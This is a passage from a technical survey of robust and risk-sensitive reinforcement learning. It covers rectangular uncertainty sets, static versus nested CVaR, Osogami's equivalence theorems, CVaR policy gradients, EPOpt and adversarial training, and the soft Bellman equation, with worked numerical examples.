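v(s) = max over a of min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) × [r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′)].

This equation differs from the ordinary Bellman equation only in its inner minimum. Iyengar proved that each application of the right-hand side still shrinks the error by a factor of γ, and that the agent loses nothing by always taking the same action in the same state.

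One step of the proof depends on the shape of the uncertainty set. The adversary minimises the expected value of the next reward plus everything after it. Iyengar moves the minimisation over later transitions inside the expectation over the next state, which brings v(s′) into the equation. This is valid only if the adversary's present choice doesn't restrict its later ones. Iyengar called this property rectangularity, after work by the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider. It means that the whole uncertainty set is the product of the separate sets 𝒫(s, a), so the adversary can choose from each set independently.

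Iyengar complained that Nilim and El Ghaoui had written down the recursion without recognising this requirement. This seems fair for their conference paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, which starts from a set of whole transition matrices and then treats each row separately, in effect replacing the set with the smallest rectangular set that contains it.

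The conference paper does show that in the rectangular game it does not matter whether the agent or the adversary commits first. Iyengar had distinguished a dynamic adversary, who may change the probabilities each time the agent returns to a state, from a static one, who fixes them for good. Against a policy that never varies, both can lower the return by the same amount. Iyengar thought that the agent should nevertheless learn from experience when the adversary is static, but learning cannot raise the guaranteed return here. The adversary can fix, for every state and action, the distribution that attains the minimum in the robust equation. The agent then faces an ordinary MDP with optimal value v, where memory does not help.

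### Uncertainty sets from data

Both papers proposed sets based on KL divergence. If an agent has tried an action with k possible results n times, then with about 95% confidence the true distribution has a KL divergence of at most c/(2n) from the observed frequencies. Here c is the 95% point of the chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, which is 3.84 when k = 2.

Suppose the agent has played the gamble 20 times and lost twice. The set then includes loss probabilities up to about 0.25, the worst mean is 2.4, and the robust agent takes the safe 4. After 100 plays with ten losses, the limit falls to about 0.16 and the worst mean rises to 5.1, so it gambles. The observed frequency is the same in both cases. An agent with a fixed α or β would not change its mind. (The chi-squared approximation is rough with only two losses.)

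For a KL limit of t, Iyengar's formula for the inner minimum is

max over β > 0 of { −(1/β) log E[exp(−βx)] − t/β },

where x is the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. This has the same form as the budget formula of Petersen, James and Dupuis, but the agent now solves it separately for each state and action. An agent that maximises worst-case expected return therefore behaves at each step as if it had an entropic risk coefficient, and that coefficient varies from place to place.

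Nilim and El Ghaoui claimed that robustness comes "at practically no extra computing cost", but Iyengar's timings showed a substantial slowdown on large problems. On random MDPs with 500 states, robust value iteration took about twice as long as ordinary value iteration. With 2,000 states, it took 650 seconds, compared with 136 for ordinary value iteration.

Iyengar also simulated problems in which the agent decides at each step whether to stop. At 95% confidence, the robust policy's value under the nominal model was about 15% lower than the ordinary policy's. Its worst-case value was more than 2.5 times as high, although this comparison favours the robust policy because it is optimised for the worst case. The two policies differed in only a few states, which may be why the loss under the nominal model was small.

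### Worst everywhere at once

Independence between states can make the adversary much stronger than the agent's uncertainty justifies. Suppose again that a machine earns 10 in each step it works and nothing while it is broken. It fails with probability θ per step, a repair succeeds with the same probability, and θ lies between 0.1 and 0.2. With γ = 0.9 and an even chance of starting in either state, the machine is worth 50 whatever θ is, because faster failures and faster repairs cancel out.

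A rectangular set drops the link between the two probabilities. Its adversary picks 0.2 for failure and 0.1 for repair, so the robust equations become

v(working) = 10 + 0.9 × [0.8 v(working) + 0.2 v(broken)],

v(broken) = 0.9 × [0.1 v(working) + 0.9 v(broken)].

The solutions are 51.4 and 24.3, with an average of 37.8. A guaranteed payment of 4 per step is worth 40, so the robust agent would exchange the machine for it, even though the machine is worth more under every model the agent considers possible.

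Iyengar gives an example in which rectangularity makes a known probability uncertain. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, each blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, reveals whether it is green, and later reveals its exact colour. The chance of red is 1/3. But a rectangular adversary can assume at the first stage that there are no blue balls, so the chance that the ball is not green is 1/3. At the second stage it can assume that there are 60 blue balls, so the chance that a ball that is not green is red is also 1/3. Multiplying the two gives a worst-case chance of red of 1/9.

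Whether rectangularity is reasonable depends on what causes the uncertainty. Iyengar compares two routing problems. Traffic may well have changed by the time a driver returns to the same junction, so independent choices make sense. In a fast data network, conditions may be much the same on the next visit, so the assumption is harder to justify.

### Links between actions and between states

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, 2013) relaxed Iyengar's assumption that each state and action has a separate uncertainty set, which is called "(s,a)-rectangularity". It allowed the adversary's choices for different actions in the same state to depend on each other, but kept different states independent, which is called "s-rectangularity". The paper also used observed histories to build uncertainty sets with probabilistic guarantees.

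When the adversary's choices for different actions are linked, a random policy can be optimal. Suppose a prize of 10 lies behind one of two doors, and the adversary chooses the probability x that it is behind the left one. An agent that always opens the same door is guaranteed nothing, but one that flips a coin to choose gets 5 on average, whatever x is. If the adversary could choose separately for each door, it would leave both empty, and randomising would not help. The agent randomises here to hedge against the adversary, without any entropy bonus. *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2020) describes fast algorithms for both kinds of rectangular set.

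Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem showed that finding the worst-case return of even one fixed policy can be NP-hard if the uncertainty set links the transition probabilities of different states. The same unknown quantity may affect many transitions along a path, and its effects multiply, so finding the worst case may be a nonconvex problem. The best policy may also have to depend on the history, because earlier transitions contain information about later ones.

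The KL budget of Petersen, James and Dupuis also links the states but avoids this difficulty. Its adversary can choose any distribution over whole runs, not only one generated by a fixed transition matrix, so the expected cost is linear in its choice.

Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proved that rectangular sets of the two kinds are the only ones for which dynamic programming gives the right worst case whatever the rewards. Other researchers had proposed sets in which a few independent factors drive all the transitions, partly to make the adversary less extreme. Dynamic programming gives the right worst case for these sets only if the reward does not depend on the next state. Even then, the worst case is the same as for the smallest rectangular set that contains them, so the factors do not make the answer less pessimistic.

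### Plans that an agent will not keep

An agent that applies a risk measure to the whole return may plan one choice and later prefer another. Suppose that with probability 0.2 the agent loses 100 and then has to choose between the gamble and the safe 4, and that otherwise nothing happens. At the start, CVaR at 0.2 is the average over the worst fifth of outcomes, which are exactly the runs that begin with the loss. Planning to gamble gives −93 and planning to play safe gives −96, so the agent plans to gamble. But if the loss occurs and the agent applies CVaR at 0.2 to what remains, the gamble is worth −5 and it takes the 4 instead.

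A criterion that avoids such reversals is time-consistent. In *Tutorial on Risk-averse Decision Making and Control*, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2017) describe time consistency as a source of difficulty whenever decisions are both risk-averse and sequential.

Andrzej Ruszczyński's *Risk-averse dynamic programming for Markov decision processes* (2010) dealt with it by nesting. The agent applies a one-step risk measure ρ to the value of the next state, and does so again at every step:

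v(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γρ(v(s′)) }.

In the example, an agent that uses nested CVaR accounts for its choice to play safe after the loss, values the whole situation at −96, and keeps to its plan.

Nesting also makes the agent far more cautious at the same α. For two plays of the gamble, the static CVaR at 0.15 is −12 and the nested CVaR is −20. For ten plays, the static value is about 23 and the nested value is −100. The nested measure takes the bad tail at every step, even though ten bad draws in a row are extremely unlikely.

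If the policy is random, Ruszczyński's measure also applies to the randomness in the agent's choice of action. Zhang and colleagues point out that the set the adversary chooses from then depends on the policy, unlike in a standard robust MDP. This difference disappears for deterministic policies.

### Osogami's two theorems

In 2012, Osogami connected the two lines of work for undiscounted MDPs with a fixed number of steps. Osogami calls a risk-sensitive MDP and a robust MDP equivalent if they have the same states and the same best action in every state, whatever the parameters.

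The first theorem concerns exponential utility. Assume that the reward r(s, a) is certain once the agent has chosen its action. By translation invariance, it comes out of the entropic risk unchanged. The rest of the return is uncertain, but

E[exp(−β × rest)] = E[ E[exp(−β × rest) | s′] ],

so its entropic risk equals the entropic risk, over the next state, of what the remainder is worth from there. Entropic risk is therefore static and nested at once. Replacing the outer risk measure by its dual representation gives

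v(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + min over p of [ Σ p(s′)v(s′) + KL(p, P(s, a))/β ] }.

The same two steps apply at s′ and at every later state. The result is a robust MDP with a KL penalty at every state where the adversary tampers.

Osogami's printed formula multiplies the KL term by the risk coefficient instead of dividing by it. At β = 0.1 this makes the penalty a hundred times too small and puts the value of the gamble at −19.8 instead of −0.68. Zhang and colleagues give the correct weight. The error does not affect the argument, but anyone who copied the formula would get a much harsher adversary than they intended.

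The second theorem replaces the penalty with a limit. Suppose the adversary may multiply each transition probability by at most 1/α, at every state and action. The set of transition probabilities the adversary can choose is rectangular, so the robust Bellman equation applies, and its inner minimum is by definition the CVaR of v(s′). By backward induction from the last step, the robust MDP and the nested CVaR problem have the same value in every state.

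Osogami then generalised the limit by using a concave function g that rises from 0 to 1. The adversary may raise the total probability of the worst outcomes from t to at most g(t). CVaR is the case g(t) = min(t/α, 1), where a small α makes the adversary ignore good outcomes altogether and a large one may not let it make bad outcomes likely enough. Other choices of g allow a compromise. If g is the average of min(t/0.2, 1) and t, the gamble's chance of loss rises from 0.1 to 0.3, so the gamble is worth 1, halfway between the CVaR of −5 and the mean of 7. Each such g corresponds to a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels, which is also coherent.

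Rewards can be random too, if their distribution does not depend on the next state. To protect against errors in that distribution, the agent applies the risk measure to each immediate reward, then adds the result to the value of future rewards. Osogami recommended this over the usual practice of applying a nested measure to the total reward.

Conversely, a robust MDP with any (s,a)-rectangular set is also a nested risk problem. By the theorem of Artzner and colleagues, the worst-case expectation over each 𝒫(s, a) is a coherent risk measure of the next state's value. The risk measure may differ between states and actions, and it need not be one that anyone would choose for its own sake.

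Osogami's theorems cover only nested objectives. They leave out the static CVaR of the whole return, which is the natural objective for someone who wants to limit losses in the worst 15% of runs. The adversary for static CVaR also multiplies probabilities, but its cap of 1/α applies to the whole run, so whatever it uses at one step is unavailable later. Over ten plays at α = 0.15, it can make a run of ten losses at most 6.7 times as likely, while the nested adversary, whose cap applies separately at each step, can make it about 170 million times as likely. The shared cap links the adversary's choices in different states, so the robust Bellman equation does not apply directly. In 2015 Chow and colleagues addressed this by tracking how much of the cap remains.

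## 2010 to 2018: training agents to maximise CVaR

An agent that maximises the static CVaR of its whole return may have to act differently on two visits to the same state, depending on the reward it has already received. Suppose it first receives a reward of 0 or 10, each with probability ½, and then chooses between a certain reward of 4 and a gamble that gives 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise. At α = 0.5, without discounting, its four possible plans have these values:

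| After a first reward of 0 | After a first reward of 10 | CVaR at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| gamble | safe | 7 |
| gamble | gamble | 5 |
| safe | safe | 4 |
| safe | gamble | 2.6 |

The best plan is to gamble after a first reward of 0 and play safe after a first reward of 10. The runs that start with 0 are then exactly the worst half, so CVaR is their mean, which gambling raises. After a first reward of 10, a lost gamble would bring the total down to −10 and put that run in the worst half. An agent that does not use its first reward to choose its next action can achieve a CVaR of at most 5, even if it randomises.

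### Adding a threshold to the state

In 2011, Bäuerle and Ott, in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, showed how to recover dynamic programming for this problem. (Average value-at-risk is another name for CVaR.) They started from Rockafellar and Uryasev's threshold formula, in which CVaR is the largest value of z − (1/α) × E[(z − return)⁺] over all thresholds z. The agent has to maximise over both z and its policy, and it can do so in either order. For a fixed z, it only has to minimise the expected shortfall below z. This is an ordinary MDP if the state includes the amount the agent still needs. After a reward r, an agent that needed z needs (z − r)/γ from the rest of the run, where the division by γ allows for the discounting of later rewards. Write w(s, z) for the smallest expected shortfall from state s. Then

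w(s, z) = min over a of γ × E[w(s′, (z − r)/γ)],

and when no steps remain, w is z if z is positive and zero otherwise. The current state and the remaining threshold contain everything the agent needs to know about its past.

In the example, the best threshold is 10. After a first reward of 0, the agent still needs 10 to reach the threshold, and it should gamble because the expected shortfall is 3, compared with 6 for the safe action. After a first reward of 10, it has already reached the threshold and should take the safe action, which has no shortfall, while the gamble has an expected shortfall of 2. The average shortfall under this plan is 1.5, so the formula gives a CVaR of 10 − 1.5/0.5 = 7.

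Finding the right z takes the most computation, because each candidate threshold requires solving a whole MDP and the value can have several local peaks as z varies. Bäuerle and Ott call the computation "quite hard" in practice. They carried it out for a gambler who starts with 5 units and plays five rounds, staking any part of the current capital in each round and winning with probability 0.8. At α = 0.877 the best policy stakes everything in every round, which yields 160 units about one time in three and nothing otherwise. At α = 0.025 the best policy never bets. The policy for α = 0.508 has a simulated CVaR of about 12.3 at that level, compared with zero for staking everything.

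Bäuerle and Ott also point out that an agent can keep its preferences consistent over time by fixing z instead of α. The remaining threshold then determines its preferences at every later step. But the criterion still ignores how well the better runs go. In one of their examples, two plans have the same CVaR although one incurs an avoidable cost of 0.5 in its better runs.

### Learning from the worst episodes

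Dynamic programming of this kind needs known transition probabilities and a small state space. Policy-gradient methods need neither. They describe the policy by a vector of parameters θ, estimate from simulated episodes how the objective changes with θ, and take a small step uphill. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, found a way to do this for static CVaR:

1. Run N episodes with the current policy and sort them by return.
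2. Take the return at position αN from the bottom, rounding up, as an estimate v of the value-at-risk.
3. For each episode with a return R of at most v, add up the gradients of log π(a) for the actions taken, and multiply the sum by R − v.
4. Add the results, divide by αN, and move θ a small step in that direction.

The derivation starts from the density f of the return. CVaR is 1/α times the integral of x f(x) over all x up to v. A change in θ alters f and also moves v, but the probability below v has to remain α, so the two effects on that probability cancel. Using this to eliminate the movement of v gives

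gradient of CVaR = (1/α) × ∫ over x ≤ v of (x − v) × (gradient of f) dx.

Since the gradient of f equals f times the gradient of log f, the integral can be written as an average that the agent can estimate from episodes. The environment's transition probabilities drop out of the gradient of log f because they do not depend on θ.

In an ordinary policy gradient, the designer may subtract any constant from the returns, but here the constant has to be v. If all returns were positive and nothing were subtracted, the update would raise the probability of the worst episodes. With v subtracted, every weight is negative or zero, so the update makes bad episodes less likely, in proportion to how far they fall below v. Tamar and colleagues show that the error from leaving v out can be arbitrarily large. Their estimate is also biased, because v comes from the same sample, but the bias shrinks like 1/√N.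 They prove convergence to a local optimum if the number of episodes per update grows, even if very slowly.

They tested the method on Tetris, with scores of 1, 4, 8 and 16 for clearing one to four lines at once. This scoring rewards the risky strategy of building up the board and waiting for a large clearance. They started from a policy partly trained with an ordinary policy gradient, then optimised CVaR at α = 0.05. The resulting player had a lower average score than one trained for the mean but scored better in its worst 5% of games, and it avoided the deep gaps that a large clearance requires. The policy depended only on the current board, not on the score so far, so even the best policy of this kind could fall short of the best static CVaR.

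With 1,000 episodes per update, only the worst 50 affect the gradient, and later researchers tried to reduce this waste of data. In a second test with α = 0.01 and 200 episodes, the estimate depended on only two episodes. Importance sampling, which simulates bad episodes more often and reweights them to correct for this, more than doubled the speed of convergence. *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs* (Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2014) presents related gradient methods for objectives that combine the mean with CVaR. These methods also converge to local optima.

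### One budget for the whole run

Osogami's theorem of 2012 linked nested CVaR to an adversary who can multiply probabilities by up to 1/α at every step. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, found the corresponding adversary for static CVaR. It multiplies the transition probability at step t by a factor δₜ, subject to two conditions: the changed probabilities at each step must still sum to 1, and along every possible trajectory

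δ₁ × δ₂ × … × δ_T ≤ 1/α.

The lowest expected return that this adversary can force equals the CVaR of the return at level α.

One direction of the proof is short. The probability of a trajectory is the product of its transition probabilities, so the adversary multiplies it by the product of the δₜ. This overall factor lies between 0 and 1/α and has mean 1, which are the conditions in the dual representation of CVaR. The other direction requires splitting any allowed factor on whole trajectories into factors for single steps. To do this, δₜ is defined as the expected overall factor just after step t divided by the expected overall factor just before it.

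These ratios can depend on the whole history. The conference version by Chow and colleagues writes each δₜ as a function of only the current state, action and next state, which is not always enough. For example, with three fair coin flips, a reward of 1 for each head, and α = 7/8, the adversary must rule out three heads in a row and no other outcome, so its choice at the third flip depends on both earlier flips. The equivalence therefore holds if the adversary has memory or the state records the relevant history.

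In the two-step example α = 0.5, so the adversary can multiply the probability of any trajectory by at most 2. Its best choice is to double the chance of a first reward of 0, which makes that reward certain and uses up the whole factor. The gamble then keeps its true odds and has an expected value of 7. An adversary for nested CVaR could also double the chance of losing the gamble, from 0.1 to 0.2, which would reduce the agent's expected return to 4.

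### Planning over risk levels

Chow and colleagues turned the shared budget into an algorithm using a decomposition of CVaR due to Pflug and Pichler. If the adversary multiplies the probability of reaching s′ by ξ(s′), the level for the rest of the run changes from y to yξ(s′). Adding this level to the state, and translating from their costs to rewards, gives

V(s, y) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ × min over ξ of Σ P(s, a, s′) ξ(s′) V(s′, yξ(s′)) },

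where each ξ(s′) lies between 0 and 1/y and the changed probabilities sum to 1.

In the example, the adversary chooses ξ = 2 for a first reward of 0, which raises the level from 0.5 to 1, so the agent becomes risk-neutral and gambles. For a first reward of 10, the adversary chooses ξ = 0, which lowers the level to 0, so the agent judges each action by its worst outcome and plays safe. The threshold method found the same plan, but here the risk level serves as the agent's memory.

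Each application of the equation shrinks the error by a factor of γ. Chow and colleagues concluded that repeated application converges to the best static CVaR for every state and level at once. That conclusion later proved false in general, and *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) examines it. Since y is continuous, their algorithm stores values only at selected levels and interpolates between them. It interpolates y × V instead of V because, for a return with finitely many values, y times the CVaR at level y is piecewise linear. With this interpolation, the adversary's choice at each step becomes a linear program. Unlike the gradient methods, this approach seemed to guarantee a global optimum.

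### Static and nested policies compared

Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, give an example in which the two kinds of CVaR lead to different choices at α = 0.1. From its starting state, an agent has a 0.9 probability of receiving a reward of 2 and stopping. Otherwise it reaches a second state, where it can choose a certain reward of 0 or a risky option that gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1.

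| Plan for the second state | Static CVaR from the start | Nested CVaR from the start |
|---|---|---|
| risky option | 0.7 | −2 |
| sure 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent with static CVaR plans to take the risk. Runs that reach the second state make up the entire worst tenth, so the agent's level rises there from 0.1 to 1 and it values the risky option at its mean of 0.7. The agent with nested CVaR keeps the level at 0.1, values the risky option at −2 and takes the sure 0. Gagne and Dayan also consider a "fixed" agent that applies CVaR at 0.1 afresh to the remaining return in each state. It plans to take the risk but declines it when it reaches the second state.

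The caution of nested CVaR compounds with every step, as in repeated plays of the gamble. In an extended version of the problem, Gagne and Dayan find that the nested agent accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid an extremely small chance of losing 5.

Nested CVaR also depends on when the agent learns the outcomes of random events. *RA-PbRL* (2024) constructs two policies with the same distribution of returns. Both have a static CVaR of 0.41 at level 0.2, but their nested CVaRs are 0.33 and 0.36. Someone who cares only about the final total has no reason to prefer either policy. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) accordingly describes the nested criterion as harder to interpret, although its advantage is that the best policy needs no memory.

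Static and nested CVaR differ partly in how the level changes. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) notes that static CVaR can take the nested form if the level varies with time and past events. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) considers nested risk measures in general and, under a stated assumption, constructs one-step risk measures that make a given policy time-consistent. Time consistency alone therefore cannot determine which criterion is right.

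### A grid with moving obstacles

Chow and colleagues tested their algorithm on a vehicle crossing a grid of 64 by 53 cells, of which 80 were obstacles, leaving 3,312 states. Each move cost 1, and a collision cost 40 and ended the run. The vehicle slipped to a random neighbouring cell with probability 0.05. The algorithm used 21 risk levels and a discount factor of 0.95, and took about two hours.

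As α fell, the planned route became longer and the chance of collision decreased. The researchers then tested the routes for α = 1 and α = 0.11 on maps in which each obstacle had moved by one cell with probability 0.5. They made 400 runs, 20 on each of 20 maps. The risk-neutral vehicle (α = 1) crashed more than 120 times and the risk-averse one (α = 0.11) crashed 5 times. Their average costs on successful runs were 18.1 and 18.9. Because costs were discounted, this difference corresponds to about ten extra moves on a route of about fifty.

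The equivalence theorem does not explain this impressive result, because the moved obstacles were outside the set of changes it protects against. At α = 0.11, the adversary can raise the chance of a slip to a particular cell from 0.0125 to about 0.11, or roughly triple it at each of two steps. It cannot put an obstacle in a free cell, because the nominal model gives a collision there a probability of zero. A more likely explanation is that the risk-averse vehicle kept its distance from obstacles because it might slip, and the same margin helped when the obstacles moved.

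That benefit depends on the nominal model including noise where robustness is needed. If the vehicle never slipped in the model, a fixed route would have only one possible outcome, and its CVaR would be the same at every α. The algorithm would then choose the lowest-cost route even if it ran alongside the obstacles, and lowering α would not move the route further from them.

### CVaR over a set of models

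A designer can include such changes by training on many models. Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) did this in *EPOpt* for simulated robots whose physical properties were uncertain. Their objective is the average expected return over the worst fraction ε of models, so it applies CVaR to uncertainty about the model instead of to chance within a known one. A transition that is impossible under one model can affect the objective if another model in the set allows it.

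In each iteration, EPOpt draws 240 models, runs one episode in each, and updates the policy using only the episodes in the worst fraction ε. It keeps ε at 1 for the first iterations, because concentrating on bad episodes from the start made learning unstable. The main test used a one-legged hopping robot with uncertain torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and inertia, and evaluated each policy on a grid of these values.

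| Training | Mean return | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| One model with average properties | 1,710 | 414 |
| Many models, ε = 1 | 3,224 | 1,354 |
| Many models, ε = 0.1 | 3,063 | 2,848 |
| Many models, ε = 0.05 | 2,889 | 2,633 |

All of the improvement in the mean comes from training on varied models. Concentrating on the worst tenth then lowers the mean by 5% but more than doubles the 10th percentile. Reducing ε further lowers both the mean and the 10th percentile.

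To test the policy against unmodelled errors, Rajeswaran and colleagues fixed the torso mass at 6 in every training model and varied only the other properties. The policy still worked over a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when the mass had varied in training. They also let the method update its distribution over models from experience. When the true mass and friction were far from the initial guess, the method found a good policy after 11 episodes on the target system, while a standard policy-gradient method starting from scratch would have needed more than 20,000.

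The algorithm departs from its stated objective by ranking single episodes. An episode with an unlucky start can enter the worst tenth even under an easy model, so the selection mixes chance with uncertainty about the model. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) separates the two by computing the policy's overall performance under each sampled model before ranking the models. It samples the models from a distribution that reflects the data collected so far.

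### An adversary that learns to push

A set of models covers only the properties that someone has thought to vary. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) argued that nobody can list every difference between a simulator and the real world, and instead represented the differences as forces. Extra friction, for example, acts like a push against the direction of motion. They trained a second agent to apply forces at chosen points, such as the robot's feet, and gave it the negative of the first agent's reward. The two agents take turns learning, each while the other is held fixed.

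The adversary's maximum force plays the role of α. Pinto and colleagues suggest that a stronger adversary corresponds to a lower percentile of returns, but they do not prove this. If the force is too large, learning becomes unstable or the task becomes impossible.

They trained 50 policies with different random starting points on each of five simulated tasks. On the four harder tasks, the average policy did better than one trained without an adversary, even when nothing disturbed it during testing. The best single policies did not improve as consistently. Adversarial training raised the best return from 5,093 to 5,444 for a running robot and from 5,418 to 5,854 for a walking one, but lowered it slightly for a hopper and a swimmer. When the researchers changed the robots' mass or friction, the adversarially trained policies lost less performance. These tests are informative because the adversary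 in training could only push the robots and never changed their mass or friction directly.

Simulators of this kind are often deterministic once the starting position and actions are fixed. A CVaR adversary could then reweight only the starting positions and the agent's random choices, whereas a force applied to the robot can move it into states that the undisturbed simulator would never produce.

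| Method | What the adversary changes | Limit | Transitions that the nominal model rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static CVaR | probabilities of whole runs | factor of 1/α per run | never |
| Nested CVaR | transition probabilities | factor of 1/α at every step | never |
| EPOpt | probabilities of models | factor of 1/ε per model | if another model in the set allows them |
| Pinto and colleagues | forces on the robot | maximum force | if a permitted force can cause them |

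### Acting on a learned distribution of returns

By 2018, several successful agents for Atari video games learned the whole distribution of returns instead of its mean, but they still chose the action with the highest mean. Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, used the distribution to make risk-sensitive choices. Their neural network takes the state of the game and a number between 0 and 1, and outputs the corresponding quantile of the return for each action. For the number 0.1, the output should be a value that the return falls below 10% of the time. To achieve this, training penalises an overestimate at 0.1 nine times as much as an underestimate of the same size.

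Averaging the output over numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 gives the mean return, and restricting the draws to between 0 and α gives the CVaR. Changing one line of the sampling procedure can therefore make the agent risk-averse, without an adversary or a search over thresholds.

Dabney and colleagues compared several such rules on six games. CVaR at 0.1 improved the score substantially in Asterix and Assault but lowered it in Q*bert and Space Invaders. These are average scores, so they do not show whether the agent's worst episodes improved. The researchers could not explain why caution raised the average in some games, but they suggested that a risk-averse agent may stay alive longer, which earns more points in many games.

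The agent applies the same α to the remaining return in every state, whatever it has already earned. Gagne and Dayan call this the "fixed" rule, and an agent that follows it may abandon its own plan. The rule does not in general maximise either static or nested CVaR, so the theorems of Chow and colleagues and of Osogami do not apply to it. Dabney and colleagues left open whether learning with such rules converges.

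## 2008 to 2019: entropy regularisation and the first signs of robustness

Entropy regularisation grew partly out of attempts to predict how people drive. Drivers don't always take the best route, so a model that assumes they do gives much of their behaviour zero probability. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) gave every route a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, which makes a slightly worse route only slightly less likely. This distribution has the highest entropy of all those that match the drivers' average behaviour. In a companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, the same group fitted such a model to over 100,000 miles of driving by more than 25 taxi drivers and used it to infer their next turns and destinations.

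Control theorists had meanwhile found that exponentials make some planning problems much easier. In 2005 Kappen showed, in *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory*, that for a certain class of noisy systems an exponential transformation turns the nonlinear Bellman equation into a linear one. Todorov (2009) worked with a discrete version. Left alone, the system moves from s to s′ with probability p(s, s′). The controller may impose any other transition probabilities u, at a cost of q(s) for being in the state plus KL(u, p) for interfering. If v(s) is the lowest total cost from s and z(s) = exp(−v(s)), then

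z(s) = exp(−q(s)) × Σ p(s, s′) z(s′).

This equation contains no maximum, so a computer can solve it as a set of linear equations. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) credits Theodorou and Todorov with connecting the two approaches in 2012.

### The soft Bellman equation

In an ordinary MDP the agent controls only its actions. Write V(s) for the soft value of a state and Q(s, a) for the value of taking action a there, counting entropy bonuses from the next state onwards:

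Q(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

In state s the agent chooses action probabilities π(a) to maximise

Σ π(a) × [Q(s, a) − τ log π(a)].

Let Z be the sum of exp(Q(s, a)/τ) over the actions, and let π*(a) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ)/Z, which is the softmax policy. The rearrangement that proved the dual representation of entropic risk turns the objective into

τ log Z − τ KL(π, π*).

This is largest when π = π*, so the soft value is

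V(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/τ).

This function is called log-sum-exp. Inserting it into the equation for Q gives the soft Bellman equation. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017) proves that the Q-values converge when this equation is applied repeatedly. If no Q-value changes by more than e, the log-sum-exp cannot change by more than e either, and discounting then multiplies the change by γ, which is less than 1.

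With n actions, V lies between the largest Q and the largest Q plus τ log n. As τ goes to zero, V approaches the largest Q, as in the ordinary Bellman equation. As τ goes to infinity, rewards become negligible beside the entropy bonus, and the agent maximises the total entropy it will collect in the future. The resulting policy can differ from choosing uniformly in each state, because one action may lead to states with more available actions.

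### A ledge and an open field

In the following grid, every step costs 1, there is no discounting, and the agent cannot turn back.

| Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| field | field | field | field | goal |
| field | field | field | field | goal |
| gap | wall | wall | wall | wall |
| start | ledge | ledge | ledge | goal |
| wall | cliff | cliff | cliff | wall |

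At the start, the agent can go right onto the ledge or up through the gap into the lower row of the field. On the ledge it can go right or step off the cliff, which subtracts 10 from the return and ends the run. Each move in the field takes it one column to the right, either in the same row or diagonally into the other. The ledge takes four steps and the field six, so an agent that maximises expected return always takes the ledge.

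At τ = 1, two equally good actions add log 2, or 0.69, to the soft value of a state. A field square k columns from the goal is therefore worth −k + 0.69k, which is −1.23 in the first column, where k = 4. The two steps up to the field subtract 2, so choosing the field is worth −3.23. Stepping off the cliff has such a low value that it adds almost nothing to the soft values of the ledge squares, which are −3.00, −2.00 and −1.00, so choosing the ledge is worth −4.00. The soft value of the start is log(exp(−4.00) + exp(−3.23)) = −2.85, and the softmax policy picks the field 68% of the time.

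| τ | Soft value of the start | Chance of taking the field | Chance of falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | −4.00 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | −3.87 | 23% | below 0.001% |
| 1 | −2.85 | 68% | 0.04% |
| 2 | −0.12 | 85% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 23.4 | 85% | 9% |
| towards infinity | grows without limit | 80% | 15% |

Because the grid is deterministic, the policy gives each complete route a probability proportional to exp(return/τ), as in the driving model of Ziebart and colleagues. The field contains 16 routes with a return of −6, and the ledge has one safe route with a return of −4. The 16 field routes are together more likely than the safe ledge route when τ log 16 exceeds 2, or τ is above about 0.72. As τ grows, all 20 routes approach equal probability, including the three that end in a fall.

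Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, explain the preference for open ground in similar terms. If a policy must stay safe, its entropy in a state cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of safe actions there, so an agent rewarded for entropy avoids states with few safe actions. In their own cliff grid, the most likely path moves further from the edge as the temperature τ rises. But a high enough temperature outweighs any fixed penalty for falling, so a designer who raises τ has to raise the penalty too.

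The policy is more random in the field, where it chooses each row half the time, than on the ledge, where at τ = 1 it steps off with a probability of at most 0.1% per square. An agent that follows the best path but acts at random a tenth of the time would step off with probability 5% per square. The softmax also has to use soft values. Boltzmann exploration, an older technique, applies a softmax to the ordinary values, here −4 and −6, and would choose the field only 12% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) distinguishes the maximum-entropy objective from Boltzmann exploration and from a common heuristic, also known as entropy regularisation, that keeps the policy random in the states it visits without steering it towards states where it can be random.

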